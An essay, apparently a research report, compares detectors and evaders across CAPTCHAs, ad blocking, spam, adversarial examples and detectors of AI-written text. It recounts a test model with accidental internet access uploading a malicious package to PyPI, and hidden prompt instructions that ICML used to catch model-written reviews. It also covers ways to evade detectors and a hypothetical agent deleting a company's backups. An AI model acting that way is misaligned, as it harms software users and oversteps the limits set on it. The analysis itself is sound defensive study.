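CAPTCHA companies now rely less on puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (probably human), based on behaviour and browser data, and each website chooses its own threshold. Visitors with low scores may still get an image puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link, because a bot that fails the behavioural check can solve the puzzle instead.

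The score depends partly on reputation, much as an email filter uses a sender's record. Earlier work by Sivakorn and others found that people signed in to a well-established Google account could skip the puzzle. Plesner told Live Science, in *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, that his team had to keep changing its bot's IP address because an address that solved many CAPTCHAs got harder ones or was blocked. In the same article, Ng Chong of the United Nations University describes a tool he built that imitates human browsing and sometimes avoids the puzzle. Imitating behaviour is therefore easy, but a supply of clean addresses and old accounts costs money.

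*Device attestation* adds a cost that is harder to avoid. A phone or computer holds a secret key in its hardware, and its maker can vouch that a request comes from a genuine device. The website checks the maker's signature without having to learn who owns the device. Suppose a fraudster buys a used phone for $50 and opens 1,000 accounts before websites stop trusting it. The phone adds five cents to the cost of each account, about 20 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA in 2010. But a bot can operate a genuine phone, so attestation doesn't show that a person made the request. It also shuts out honest people whose devices have no such key.

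Many websites no longer want to keep every bot out. Fortune (2026) lists Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among the companies that have launched tools for AI agents to use. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) describes the new problem as telling useful bots from wasteful or malicious ones. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* says companies also need to know which customer an agent represents and what it should be allowed to do. Both firms sell products or advice in this market, but the problem is real for any shop whose customers send agents to buy things.

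One answer is a *signed agent*. The company that runs the agent signs its requests, much as DKIM signs email, so the website can tell whose agent is visiting. The website can then admit the agent, limit it, or hold the company responsible. As with email, a signed request can still be harmful, and signing doesn't expose agents that don't sign. Fortune notes that detection systems can count only bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, which leaves out agents that imitate a person's browser.

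### Do CAPTCHAs still raise the cost of abuse?

HCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, replies that puzzles remain useful because they slow attacks and make them more expensive. It adds that most visitors to its paying customers' sites never see a puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues had reached a similar view years earlier. In a passage quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), they describe CAPTCHAs as a cheap way to hinder attackers that spares users heavier checks but works "less efficiently over time".

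Whether the friction is worthwhile depends on who bears it. Suppose a website receives a million honest visits and 10,000 from bots, and a puzzle takes a person 20 seconds. If every visitor has to solve one, honest people spend about 5,600 hours, while the bots' owner can pay a solving service $20 at the common 2010 price. If a risk score sends only 2% of honest visitors to a puzzle, they spend about 110 hours. The friction is therefore most worthwhile when few people see the puzzles and each fake account or comment is worth a fraction of a cent. Free solvers reduce even that benefit, although attackers still need time and fresh IP addresses.

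In a 2026 incident at Anthropic, a CAPTCHA delayed an AI model but did not stop it. The company was testing the hacking skills of a restricted Claude model, which had internet access by mistake. The model got stuck on the CAPTCHA while trying to register an account on PyPI, a public library of software. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same images until the puzzle expired. Hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript deal with the CAPTCHA, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). Such a delay would ruin a scheme that needed 10,000 accounts, but the model needed only one, and it did upload a malicious package.

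## Control of the device, and how ad blocking has held up

A website that uses a CAPTCHA doesn't control its visitors' computers, so a bot's owner can alter the browser and fake mouse movements. In ad blocking, the detector runs on the user's own computer, and the evader's web page has to pass through the detector to reach the screen.

A *control point* is a place that all traffic must pass through and where the detector's owner sets the rules. A browser can be one, because it handles everything a web page displays. An app store is another, and an AI developer has one when its agents run on its own servers. The owner can inspect or change whatever passes through, but still has to work out which items are unwanted.

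The ad blocker is usually an *extension*, a small program that the user adds to the browser. The publisher evades the blocker by changing the page so that the blocker misses the ads. The roles swap when the publisher adds a script to detect which visitors use a blocker, because the blocker then has to evade the script.

### Filter lists

Most blockers use *filter lists*, which describe where known ads come from and how web pages label them. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that stops the browser from requesting any address containing ".com/doubleclick/" (DoubleClick is an advertising service). Another rule hides any part of a page labeled "Ad3Right". A publisher can get past either rule by changing the address or the label, and somebody then has to write a new rule.

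Volunteers do this work for EasyList, the best-known list. In 2015 they added about 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000. Anyone can read the list, suggest changes, or start a rival version, according to the history of ad blocking in *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026).

The volunteers get good labels for missed ads, because a user who sees an ad knows at once that the blocker failed. Users are less likely to notice when the blocker hides something harmless. In 2016, a faulty entry in a list used by the extension Adblock Plus hid editorial material on a German publisher's websites, as The IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) recounts. Earlier research cited by Gamba and colleagues found that such mistakes could last for weeks or months, and that about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking requests did nothing in typical browsing.

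Filter lists can still catch some disguised trackers. Many websites now send data to Google Analytics, which tracks visitors, through their own web addresses instead of Google's. *SST-Guard* (2026) found that a list of tracker rules blocked 93.5% of 40,199 such requests. But three kinds of pattern accounted for about 90% of the blocked requests, and the rules depend heavily on websites leaving Google's standard format unchanged, so a website that changed the format could probably get through.

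### The four states of the contest

Storey and colleagues disagreed with the common view that publishers and blockers would keep escalating forever. In their model, a user and a publisher are always in one of four states:

- **Ads visible:** the user has no blocker, or the blocker misses the ads.
- **Ads hidden:** the blocker works, and the publisher doesn't know about it.
- **Blocker detected:** the publisher can ask the user to turn the blocker off, or withhold the page.
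- **Script disabled:** the blocker stops both the ads and the publisher's detection script.

Six moves lead from one state to another.

| Who moves | Move | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Install or improve a blocker | Ads visible | Ads hidden |
| Publisher | Disguise the ads | Ads hidden | Ads visible |
| Publisher | Add a detection script | Ads hidden | Blocker detected |
| User | Conceal the blocker from the script | Blocker detected | Ads hidden |
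| User | Disable the script | Blocker detected | Script disabled |
| Publisher | Disguise the script | Script disabled | Blocker detected |

Once an ad blocker can disable a publisher's scripts, the publisher can only try to disguise them, because a web page can't switch off a browser extension. The two sides can then repeat the cycle of disguising and disabling scripts.

Storey and colleagues argued that users have the advantage, for these reasons:

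1. The browser outranks the page. A publisher's script can learn what is on the screen only by asking the browser, and a blocker can change the answer.
2. Ads must stay recognisable to people. American and European rules against misleading advertising require this.
3. Software can recognise ads by the same signs that people use, such as the word "Sponsored" or the small AdChoices icon that many advertisers display. It can ignore the page's hidden code, which publishers can easily change.
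4. A publisher therefore can't hide ads from the software without also hiding them from people, which would break the law. Nor can the publisher reliably find out who is using a blocker.

The first premise holds only if the user controls the browser. Storey and colleagues admitted that browser makers who earn money from advertising might not cooperate, and that some devices restrict what users can change. They expected at least some browser makers to keep allowing blockers as long as users wanted them.

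### Tests on Facebook and on 50 websites

Facebook had given researchers a reason to look for a new method of blocking ads. In August 2016 it changed the code of its pages so that filter lists could no longer distinguish ads from ordinary posts. Adblock Plus worked around this within days, but Facebook changed the code again, and Adblock Plus was still failing to block ads in the news feed the following year. Storey and colleagues report that the change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's advertising revenue from desktop computers.

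Their own tool looked for the "Sponsored" label and identified all 50 Facebook ads in a test. A second version looked for the AdChoices icon on news websites. It found 208 of the 212 frames that contained the icon and wrongly flagged three of the other 241. But in a separate sample of 173 ads, only 62% carried the icon, and about a fifth had no label at all. Advertisers don't always make their ads recognisable, even though the law may require it.

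Researchers tested whether a blocker could avoid detection on 50 websites known to use anti-blocking scripts. Many of these scripts place a fake ad on the page and check whether it disappears. The researchers' blocker covered ads with blank space and altered the browser's responses to the scripts' checks, so the page appeared unchanged to the scripts. It hid the ads on all 50 websites without being detected. The blocker still had to let the ads download, because a website's server can detect when a browser doesn't request them. This method therefore doesn't stop advertisers from tracking the user.

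They also disabled the scripts on all 50 websites. However, the websites used 40 different detection methods, so a volunteer would have to keep writing separate rules for many of them. No publisher had yet had a chance to respond to the new blocker.

Facebook responded to the tool that looked for its labels. In the comments under Princeton CITP's *The future of ad blocking*, Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers, wrote that Facebook had twice changed its pages in ways that broke the tool, which still relied by accident on some hidden code to find possible ads. The team fixed it both times, but a single undergraduate was maintaining it, and Narayanan conceded that Facebook could give them "the run around".

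### Fooling blockers that look at images

A blocker can avoid dealing with hidden code by examining an image of the finished page. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested seven visual methods for recognising ads or their labels, and fooled all of them with changes that people would barely notice.

In one attack, researchers laid a 99% transparent pattern over whole web pages. The pages looked normal to a person, but the blocker missed every ad in 20 test screenshots. The pattern also worked on websites they had not used to design it, which means many publishers could use the same one. In another attack, they added a harmless-looking strip to the bottom of the page, and the blocker mistook it for an ad on 19 of the 20 pages. A publisher could use such a strip as bait to detect the blocker.

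These attacks work because the blocker runs on users' computers, so publishers can test privately against a copy. The blocker also has to judge each page almost immediately, without removing anything the user wants. Tramèr and colleagues point out that CAPTCHA designers have a harder job than publishers because they don't have a copy of the solver they are trying to defeat.

The attacks defeat the third premise, that software can recognise an ad whenever people can. They are consistent with the second, since the ads and their labels still look the same to people. The classifiers are several years old, and current models are much better at understanding images, which might make the attacks harder. But publishers could still test their ads against any model that runs on the user's computer.

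The first premise still holds, though more strongly for some blockers than for others. Tramèr and colleagues describe ways for a page to detect that an extension has altered what the browser returns to it. For example, the page can open a new frame inside itself and get an unaltered copy of the browser's functions. A blocker built into the browser can avoid this by changing only the picture on the screen, which the page's scripts can't see.

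The second premise is weaker for ads that imitate news articles. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) studied such ads, including one for an anti-ageing serum written as a personal story. If readers can't easily tell that such a page is an ad, a blocker that copies human judgement will struggle too. A filter list may still catch it if it comes from a known advertising address.

### Chrome's new rules for extensions

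Google makes Chrome and earns much of its money from advertising. In 2018 it announced *Manifest V3*, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. Previously, an ad blocker could inspect each request as the browser made it and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. The basic allowance is 30,000 blocking rules per extension, with a ceiling of 330,000 across all of a user's extensions.

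Google said the change would improve security and speed. Some extensions had stolen users' data, and the old rules gave every extension broad access to what users did online. Makers of ad blockers feared their products would work less well.

*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites that carry ads. The new versions blocked an average of 0.04 fewer ads per website, a difference far from statistically significant, and they blocked trackers about as well as before. This is less surprising given how many of EasyList's rules already had no effect.

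However, the researchers left out websites that tried to stop ad blockers, where a blocker most needs to adapt quickly. Their results show that the new versions can block ordinary ads, but not how well they cope with a publisher who keeps changing the page. The new versions also work well partly because Google raised its original limits after the makers of blockers complained, and Google could tighten the rules again.

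Users can respond by changing browsers. Firefox still supports the older, more powerful kind of extension, and Brave has a built-in blocker. In July 2026, DuckDuckGo's browser began blocking YouTube ads by default, using filter lists from the blocker uBlock Origin, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026). These browsers support Storey and colleagues' prediction that some browser makers would continue to allow blocking, though only people willing to switch benefit.

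Browser makers can also use their control of the browser against advertisers. Chrome has removed some especially intrusive ads since 2019, following standards from an industry group that Google helped found. An advertising trade body has complained that Apple can remotely block advertising companies in its Safari browser, with no notice or appeal (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab says Apple can block ad vendors remotely*). In both cases, the browser maker decides which ads get through, and its interests may differ from the user's.

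### YouTube, merged ads and apps

YouTube can withhold videos from people who block ads. It warns on its help page that blocking ads breaks its terms and that it may stop playback for people who continue, according to the Swedish website Adblock (2026). Users can allow the ads, pay for a subscription, or keep the blocker and risk losing access. TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers* suggests that many people are willing to pay, but it doesn't show how many subscribed because YouTube had stopped their blocker from working.

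More ads also give people more reason to block them. In July 2026, YouTube users complained of three ads in a row and interruptions every three or four minutes (Siddiqui, 2026, *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge*). Some were considering subscribing, and others were considering using an ad blocker.

A video service can make ads harder to block by merging them into the video before sending it. A filter list can block the request for an ad that arrives as a separate file, but an ad in the same stream as the programme has no separate request, so the blocker has to detect where the ad begins and ends. The service may reveal this, for instance by sending the player the times to show a "skip" button. But even a perfect detector might not save the viewer any time. If the service withholds the next part of the programme until a 30-second ad would have finished, the blocker can only show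 a blank screen until then.

Online radio already works in a similar way, with music, speech and ads in one stream. Tramèr and colleagues tested a program that recognises radio ads by their sound and turns the volume down. When they added noise that listeners could hardly hear, the program missed the ads.

In a phone app, the publisher also writes the software that displays the ads, so the user has no browser to control. Some blockers pass the phone's traffic through a filter, but an app can refuse any connection unless it can verify that the connection goes directly to the publisher's server. Other blockers block the addresses of known advertising servers, which fails when the ads come from the same server as the app's other content. A blocker could examine the screen instead, but it might need deeper access to the phone than Apple or Google normally allows.

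### The German court cases

Control of the device helps users only if the law lets them have ad blockers. The publisher Axel Springer has spent years suing Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus. Eyeo lets through some ads that meet its standards for acceptable advertising. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2025), advertisers must disclose their turnover and pay a fee to have their ads let through, though users can choose to block these ads too.

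Springer first argued that this was unfair competition, and finally lost in 2018. In 2019, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent a separate antitrust case back to a lower court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Federal Court said that an ad blocker could be unlawful if its maker dominated the market, but that deciding this required a full balancing of interests.

heise online's *Copyright* describes Springer's next claim, which was that Adblock Plus infringes copyright because a website is a computer program and the blocker alters it without permission. Two Hamburg courts rejected this claim, the second in 2023. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the second judgment and sent the case back, because the Hamburg court had not explained clearly enough which part of the website copyright might protect, or why the blocker did not interfere with it.

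The ruling does not make ad blocking illegal. Even if the Hamburg court finds that Adblock Plus alters a protected program, Eyeo would still have other defences. According to the IPKat, a legal blog, a publisher who puts a website online for anyone to read may have implicitly agreed to the copying needed to display it, even with the ads removed. But if Springer eventually won, a court could restrict software that publishers have failed to defeat by technical means.

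American law could also matter more for video than for ordinary web pages. Storey and colleagues thought a law against breaking copy protection would seldom apply to ad blockers because few publishers copy-protected their articles, but they noted that such protection was more common for audio and video.

### Who is ahead

*Privacy vs. Profit* cites an estimate that 31.5% of internet users worldwide use an ad blocker, which would be well over a billion people. In August 2024, the study counted more than 133 million users of the eight Chrome extensions it examined. That count may include some people more than once, because they installed several of the extensions, and it leaves out people who use only other extensions or browsers with a built-in blocker. An industry estimate for 2016 was 11%, but differences in method may explain part of the increase.

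On ordinary websites, users with a good blocker are ahead, and most publishers don't seem to try very hard to stop them. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) tested 2,300 popular web pages with its own set of 181 blocking rules, and 32 pages (1.4%) showed a warning about ad blockers. Standard filter lists might have triggered more warnings. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites were trying to detect blockers in 2018, but a website can detect blockers without showing a warning.

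Publishers may avoid strict walls against ad blockers because turning visitors away is expensive. Suppose a news website shows a wall to 100,000 visitors with blockers. If 20,000 of them turn off the blocker and each brings in two cents from ads, the website earns $400. But if many of the others leave, including 50 who would have bought a $10 subscription, it loses $500. In experiments at Forbes described by Gamba and colleagues, strict walls reduced readers' engagement, especially among less loyal readers. YouTube can be stricter because many of its videos are not available elsewhere.

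This makes it hard to tell how much of the blockers' success comes from control of the browser. Publishers are also more restrained than spammers or malware authors, because they must obey advertising law and avoid driving readers away. Facebook had more to gain from fighting ad blockers, and it defeated Adblock Plus even in browsers that users controlled. But uBlock Origin could still block Facebook's ads in 2017, because it could examine a clue in the page's code that Adblock Plus could not. Narayanan guessed that Facebook could easily have removed the clue but didn't bother, because uBlock Origin had too few users to matter.

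On YouTube, neither side has a secure lead. Blockers still work in some browsers, but YouTube supplies the videos and can stop playback. Publishers are clearly ahead inside their own apps, where they control the software and users can do little to change it.

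## Which conditions separate the wins from the losses

The five histories suggest six conditions that help defenders. The table shows how far each contest met them. Its verdicts depend on whether the defender kept losses small and stable at a tolerable false positive rate.

| | Email spam | Stolen cards | Malware | CAPTCHAs | Ad blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Durable signal** | Partly: spam needs a pitch, but the wording can change | Partly: thieves often break the cardholder's habits | Yes, but honest programs behave similarly | No: bots lose nothing by reading better | Mostly: people must be able to see the ad |
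| **Costly identity** | Yes: a good sending record takes time | Partly: a blocked card is useless, but thieves can get others | No: a new variant costs almost nothing | Not at first; now partly, through old accounts and clean addresses | No: blocking the publisher would block the page too |
| **Reliable labels** | Mostly: users report spam they recognise | Yes: cardholders dispute strange charges | Partly: victims may notice nothing | No: a website seldom learns who solved the puzzle | Yes for missed ads, which users see at once |
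| **A party that pays and can act** | Partly: providers carry the junk, but users bear the fraud | Mostly: issuers or shops pay, and both can act | Partly: customers suffer most of the damage | Yes: the website suffers the abuse and sets the test | Yes: users see the ads and choose the blocker |
| **No private testing** | Mostly: tests pass through the provider's servers | Yes: every test is a payment the issuer sees | No: anyone can buy the product | No: solvers can practise on saved puzzles | No: publishers can install the blocker |
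| **Control point** | Yes: the provider receives every message | Yes: the issuer approves every payment | Partly: strong on iPhones, weaker on Windows | Partly: the website doesn't control the visitor's device | Yes in browsers, no in apps |
| **Verdict** | Won against bulk spam, not against targeted phishing | Won on losses | Partly won | Lost, though puzzles still add a small cost | Won on most websites, lost in apps, undecided on YouTube |

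Google doesn't publish how much legitimate mail it blocks, and the card issuers don't publish how many legitimate payments they decline, so the verdicts on email and cards are based on little evidence about false positives.

### Necessary, helpful and interchangeable conditions

Every detector in the table that won had a control point. Ad blockers mostly succeed in browsers and mostly fail in apps, even though the users and ads are much the same. This is partly true almost by definition, since a detector that evaders can go around is unlikely to win. But a control point is not enough, because banks approve every transfer that a scam victim makes and still lose a lot of money to scammers.

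Reliable labels also seem almost necessary. The same banks have kept card fraud fairly stable but struggled with push payment scams, which victims often report much later, although these scams are also harder to spot because they lack the odd behaviour that gives a card thief away. Apple may be an exception, because iPhones have avoided mass malware outbreaks largely by running only approved software, which depends less on learning afterwards which programs did harm.

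A durable signal seems able to make up for the lack of a hard-to-replace identity, and vice versa. Ad blockers can't make it hard for a publisher to get a new identity, but an ad has to be visible to work, which gives blockers a durable signal. Spam filters found few durable signals in the wording of messages and came to rely on the sender's record. The original CAPTCHAs had neither, and they are the clearest loss. But changing the puzzles held off bots for years, so a defender who responds quickly can apparently manage without either condition for a while.

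Liability reduces losses but doesn't seem to determine who wins. The United States, where shops often pay for fraud that issuers approve, has twice the card fraud rate of the rest of the world, but even that rate is low. Websites suffered from bots and could change their CAPTCHAs at any time, but they still lost.

Preventing evaders from testing privately helps most when they are willing to do a lot of testing. Malware authors paid for private tests, while publishers have mostly not bothered to test against ad blockers, even though they can read the filter lists for free.

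On this evidence, a defender needs a control point, labels good enough to correct the detector, and a trait or identity that evaders can't easily change. Even all three don't guarantee a win. Adblock Plus ran in browsers that users controlled, users immediately saw every ad it missed, and Facebook's ads had to be visible, yet Facebook kept getting its ads past the blocker for months.

### A filter and a spammer as a game

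Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a filter should account for spammers disguising their messages. Suppose a filter flags any message that scores above 5 points, and each innocent word a spammer adds lowers the score by 2. A message that gets through is worth 10 to the spammer, minus 3 for each added word, because those words distract from the sales pitch.

To get past the filter, a message that scores 10 needs three innocent words, which lower its score to 4. Together they cost 9, so the spammer adds them. A message that scores 14 would need five words at a total cost of 15, so the spammer doesn't add them and the filter catches the message.

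The filter's owner can make the same calculation and look for messages that contain the pitch and those three words. Suppose 200 disguised spam messages and two legitimate ones fit that description. If losing a legitimate message is 10 times as bad as delivering a spam message, flagging them all is as bad as delivering 20 spam messages. That is better than delivering 200, so the filter should flag them. If losing a legitimate message is 1,000 times as bad, flagging them all is as bad as delivering 2,000 spam messages, so the filter should deliver them all.

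Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter designed to anticipate the additions missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 of those messages, and a filter designed to anticipate the replacements missed 164.

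These results overstate the defender's advantage, because the filter was given the exact penalty to the spammer for each change and the exact value of a success. The advantage also depended on moving last. When both sides kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, so they looked innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

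The model lets us define a durable signal more exactly, as a feature that costs the evader more to change than a success is worth. If removing the product's name costs 11, the name is a durable signal against a spammer who earns 10 per message, but not against someone who stands to earn 1,000.

### How many tests an evader needs

Real spammers don't know how a filter scores words. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages a spammer would need to make up for that. As in their good-word attack, the spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, but now tries to get the sales pitch through with as few changes as possible.

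Their method starts from the delivered message and undoes its differences from the pitch one at a time, keeping each step if the message still gets through. It then tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single different one. Lowd and Meek proved that when no such step works, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. The proof covers linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which add up a score for each word. The number of tests grows as a power of the number of words, far more slowly than if the method tried every combination.

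More complicated rules can force the evader into a hopeless search, but the example given is a filter that delivers only two particular messages, which nobody could use for email.

Across combinations of filter and word list, each run 1,000 times, the median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, and the median number of changes per disguise ranged from 10 to 34. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed. The method couldn't start in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, though Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually avoid this by starting from different messages.

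Whether 9,000 tests is a lot depends on whether the defender can see them. A malware author with a private copy of the detector can run them all unnoticed. But if an email provider closes each account after 100 suspicious messages, and a new account costs $1, then 9,000 tests cost $90 and 261,000 cost $2,610. Seeing the tests and making identities costly therefore each help a defender more when combined. Lowd and Meek left open whether retraining the filter often would make earlier tests useless.

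### Ten years of broken defences

Research on *adversarial examples* shows how a detector fares when almost none of the six conditions are met. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but in a way that makes a model get it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a model recognises with 88% confidence. After a tiny alteration, the model classifies it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

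Carlini counts over 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and says researchers made very little progress. In many of his own papers, he breaks other people's defences. One defence, from a leading security conference, classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and its designers' own attack raised its accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack pushed in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. He doesn't think bad papers are the whole problem, because even the best defences improved little in the four years after 2020.

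The attackers in this research have a complete copy of the model, can alter any pixel, and lose nothing when an attempt fails. Carlini suspects researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem. Banks and email providers give their attackers far fewer advantages. The failures in this research are therefore strongest as evidence against defences that rely only on the model's accuracy. They are also a reason to distrust any defence that only its designers have attacked.

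Language models may be harder to defend than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that nobody has an exact definition of a "harmful" answer, that attackers can write anything they like, and that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Carlini says he can check a defence for images in two days, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do that for a language model. Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that defending against jailbreaks might be simpler because the defence only has to prevent certain behaviour, while an image classifier has to be right about everything.

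### Objections to the comparison

Five cases are too few to establish general rules, and the conditions came from the same histories that seem to confirm them. With six conditions and five cases, some combination will always fit. Comparisons within a case are better evidence because many other factors stay the same when a person moves from a browser to an app, or when a bank's customer falls for a scam instead of losing a card number. But there are only a handful of these comparisons, and none is a controlled experiment.

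The conditions also overlap. A provider with a control point can watch evaders' tests, collect labels and block senders, so we can't tell from Gmail's success which of these mattered most. Comparing ad blocking with malware detection helps a little. In both, evaders can replace identities easily and test in private, but ad blockers, which get labels faster and have a stronger control point, have done better.

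A simpler explanation for that difference might be that publishers don't fight as hard as criminals do. The five cases do less to rule this out than any other alternative. Email filters beat bulk spammers who earned a few dollars per million messages, but they do much worse against a phisher who has studied one company. Facebook beat Adblock Plus when it had a good reason to try. Defenders may have won more because their opponents needed large numbers of cheap attempts than because of the conditions themselves.

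Defenders' wealth explains less about which side wins. Google is one of the world's richest companies, and attackers still beat its CAPTCHAs, while volunteers maintain the best-known list for blocking web ads.

A stable loss rate for one method of attack can also hide a shift to other methods. British card fraud losses have held steady, but push payment scams now cost almost as much. Nobody knows how many of the scammers would otherwise have been stealing card numbers. If many would have been, the banks contained one method of theft without making their customers much safer. The same doubt applies to malware detection, because some intruders log in with stolen passwords instead of using malware. The verdicts in the table therefore apply to methods of attack and are weaker evidence about the total harm.

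### AI-written text as a test case

The conditions are not based on evidence from detectors of AI-written text, so these detectors offer a separate test of them. The test is not blind, because much of that evidence was already public. An evader might be a student who hands in an essay written by a model. Many evaders use a *humanizer*, a program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors.

Detectors of AI-written essays lack most of these conditions. Students lose nothing by making the text sound less like a machine's, so the signal isn't durable. Teachers seldom find out for certain who wrote an essay, and they see only the finished text. Anyone can test a draft on a commercial detector before handing it in. Students do have identities that are hard to replace, because they can't enrol under a new name after each accusation. We should therefore expect detectors to catch careless students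 and miss those who make an effort to evade them.

A theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) supports the pessimistic half of that prediction. It concerns the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*²/2

where *TV* measures how different the two kinds of writing are, from 0 (statistically identical) to 1 (no overlap). If *TV* is 0.5, no detector can exceed 0.875. If models improve until it is 0.2, the limit drops to 0.68. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that the difference grows quickly with more text from the same source, so a detector that can't judge one post may still be able to judge an account with a hundred. Neither result establishes how different real human and AI writing are.

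Commercial detectors do very well on AI text that nobody has disguised. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages and 297 that models had written from a short prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each of the three missed at most two of the AI passages. When the models imitated a particular author from five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18%.

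Humanizers can reduce detection far more. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran AI-rewritten abstracts of 642 research papers through a commercial humanizer, and Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero missed at least 96% of them. But Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had found Pangram robust to humanizers in their test, and *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught about 95% of 3,592 humanized texts. These results suggest that a detector without a durable signal can sometimes beat evasion, as CAPTCHAs once did. They don't show that Pangram 4 fixed the earlier weakness, because the texts and humanizers differed between tests.

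Older evasion methods also become less effective. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set detectors to flag 1% of human texts and tested a paraphrasing program that had defeated earlier detectors. The program lowered the catch rate of Binoculars, a detector built on open models, only from 74% to 68%, but replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered it to 30%.

Humanizing a text can make it less accurate. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) found that each of 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, so changing them did little harm. The tools that evaded detectors best were not reliably less accurate than the rest. An error such as a wrong date may not bother a student who only wants to pass, though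 it could embarrass a newspaper.

False positives are a bigger problem than Epoch AI's figures suggest, because many people openly use AI to polish their own writing. Karr and colleagues found that the two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that a model had only reworded, though they flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. An honest author who polishes a text with AI may be more likely to be flagged than a cheat who uses a humanizer. Washington State University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026, partly because of false positives, and WSU's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026) lists six other universities that have banned its use in misconduct cases.

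The prediction was about half right. As predicted, detectors catch careless users and have lost badly to at least one humanizer. But the conditions gave no reason to expect so few false positives on untouched human writing, or such a strong result for Pangram 4.

Detection worked better for the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, when they added some of the missing conditions. They controlled the papers that reviewers received, and hid instructions in them that would subtly alter any review a model wrote. The reviewers had also submitted papers of their own, which the organisers could reject. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who were caught using AI after agreeing not to. ICML concedes that the trick is easy to avoid once people know about it, and that it may have caught only the most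 careless reviewers.

In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human writing from a machine's. They expect magazines that want only human work to have to limit submissions to authors they trust, much as email filters came to depend on a sender's record. That would make it harder for unknown writers to get a first story read.

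## When one missed attack is enough

Spam and card fraud do harm roughly in proportion to how much gets through. Suppose swindlers send 100,000 scam messages that would each cost somebody $100, and a filter misses one in 1,000. Losses fall from $10 million to $10,000, which most people would call a win for the defenders.

Now suppose the 100,000 messages are requests to an AI model for help in making a weapon, and an attacker needs only one good answer. A filter with the same miss rate lets 100 of them through, and any one could lead to a catastrophe. An AI agent can also do its harm in one act, such as deleting a company's records and their backups. Nobody can undo these harms the way a bank can refund a stolen payment.

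The main limit on the comparison with older contests is that spam filters and card issuers could tolerate regular misses while they improved. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how defenders would do if the first miss were a disaster.

### How small chances add up

If each try gets past a detector with probability *q*, then it fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

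1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.001, this chance is about 1% after 10 tries, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 tries would require a detector that misses only one try in 100,000. The formula gives the same result whether one person makes all the tries or 1,000 people make one each, so a service that gains users becomes riskier even if its detector stays just as good.

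The formula also counts successes that the attacker fails to recognise. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies models that attempt a problem repeatedly, starts by assuming a perfect way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Somebody who needs an AI's help to make a weapon may lack one, so the formula can overstate the danger from a single answer.

### When misses are correlated

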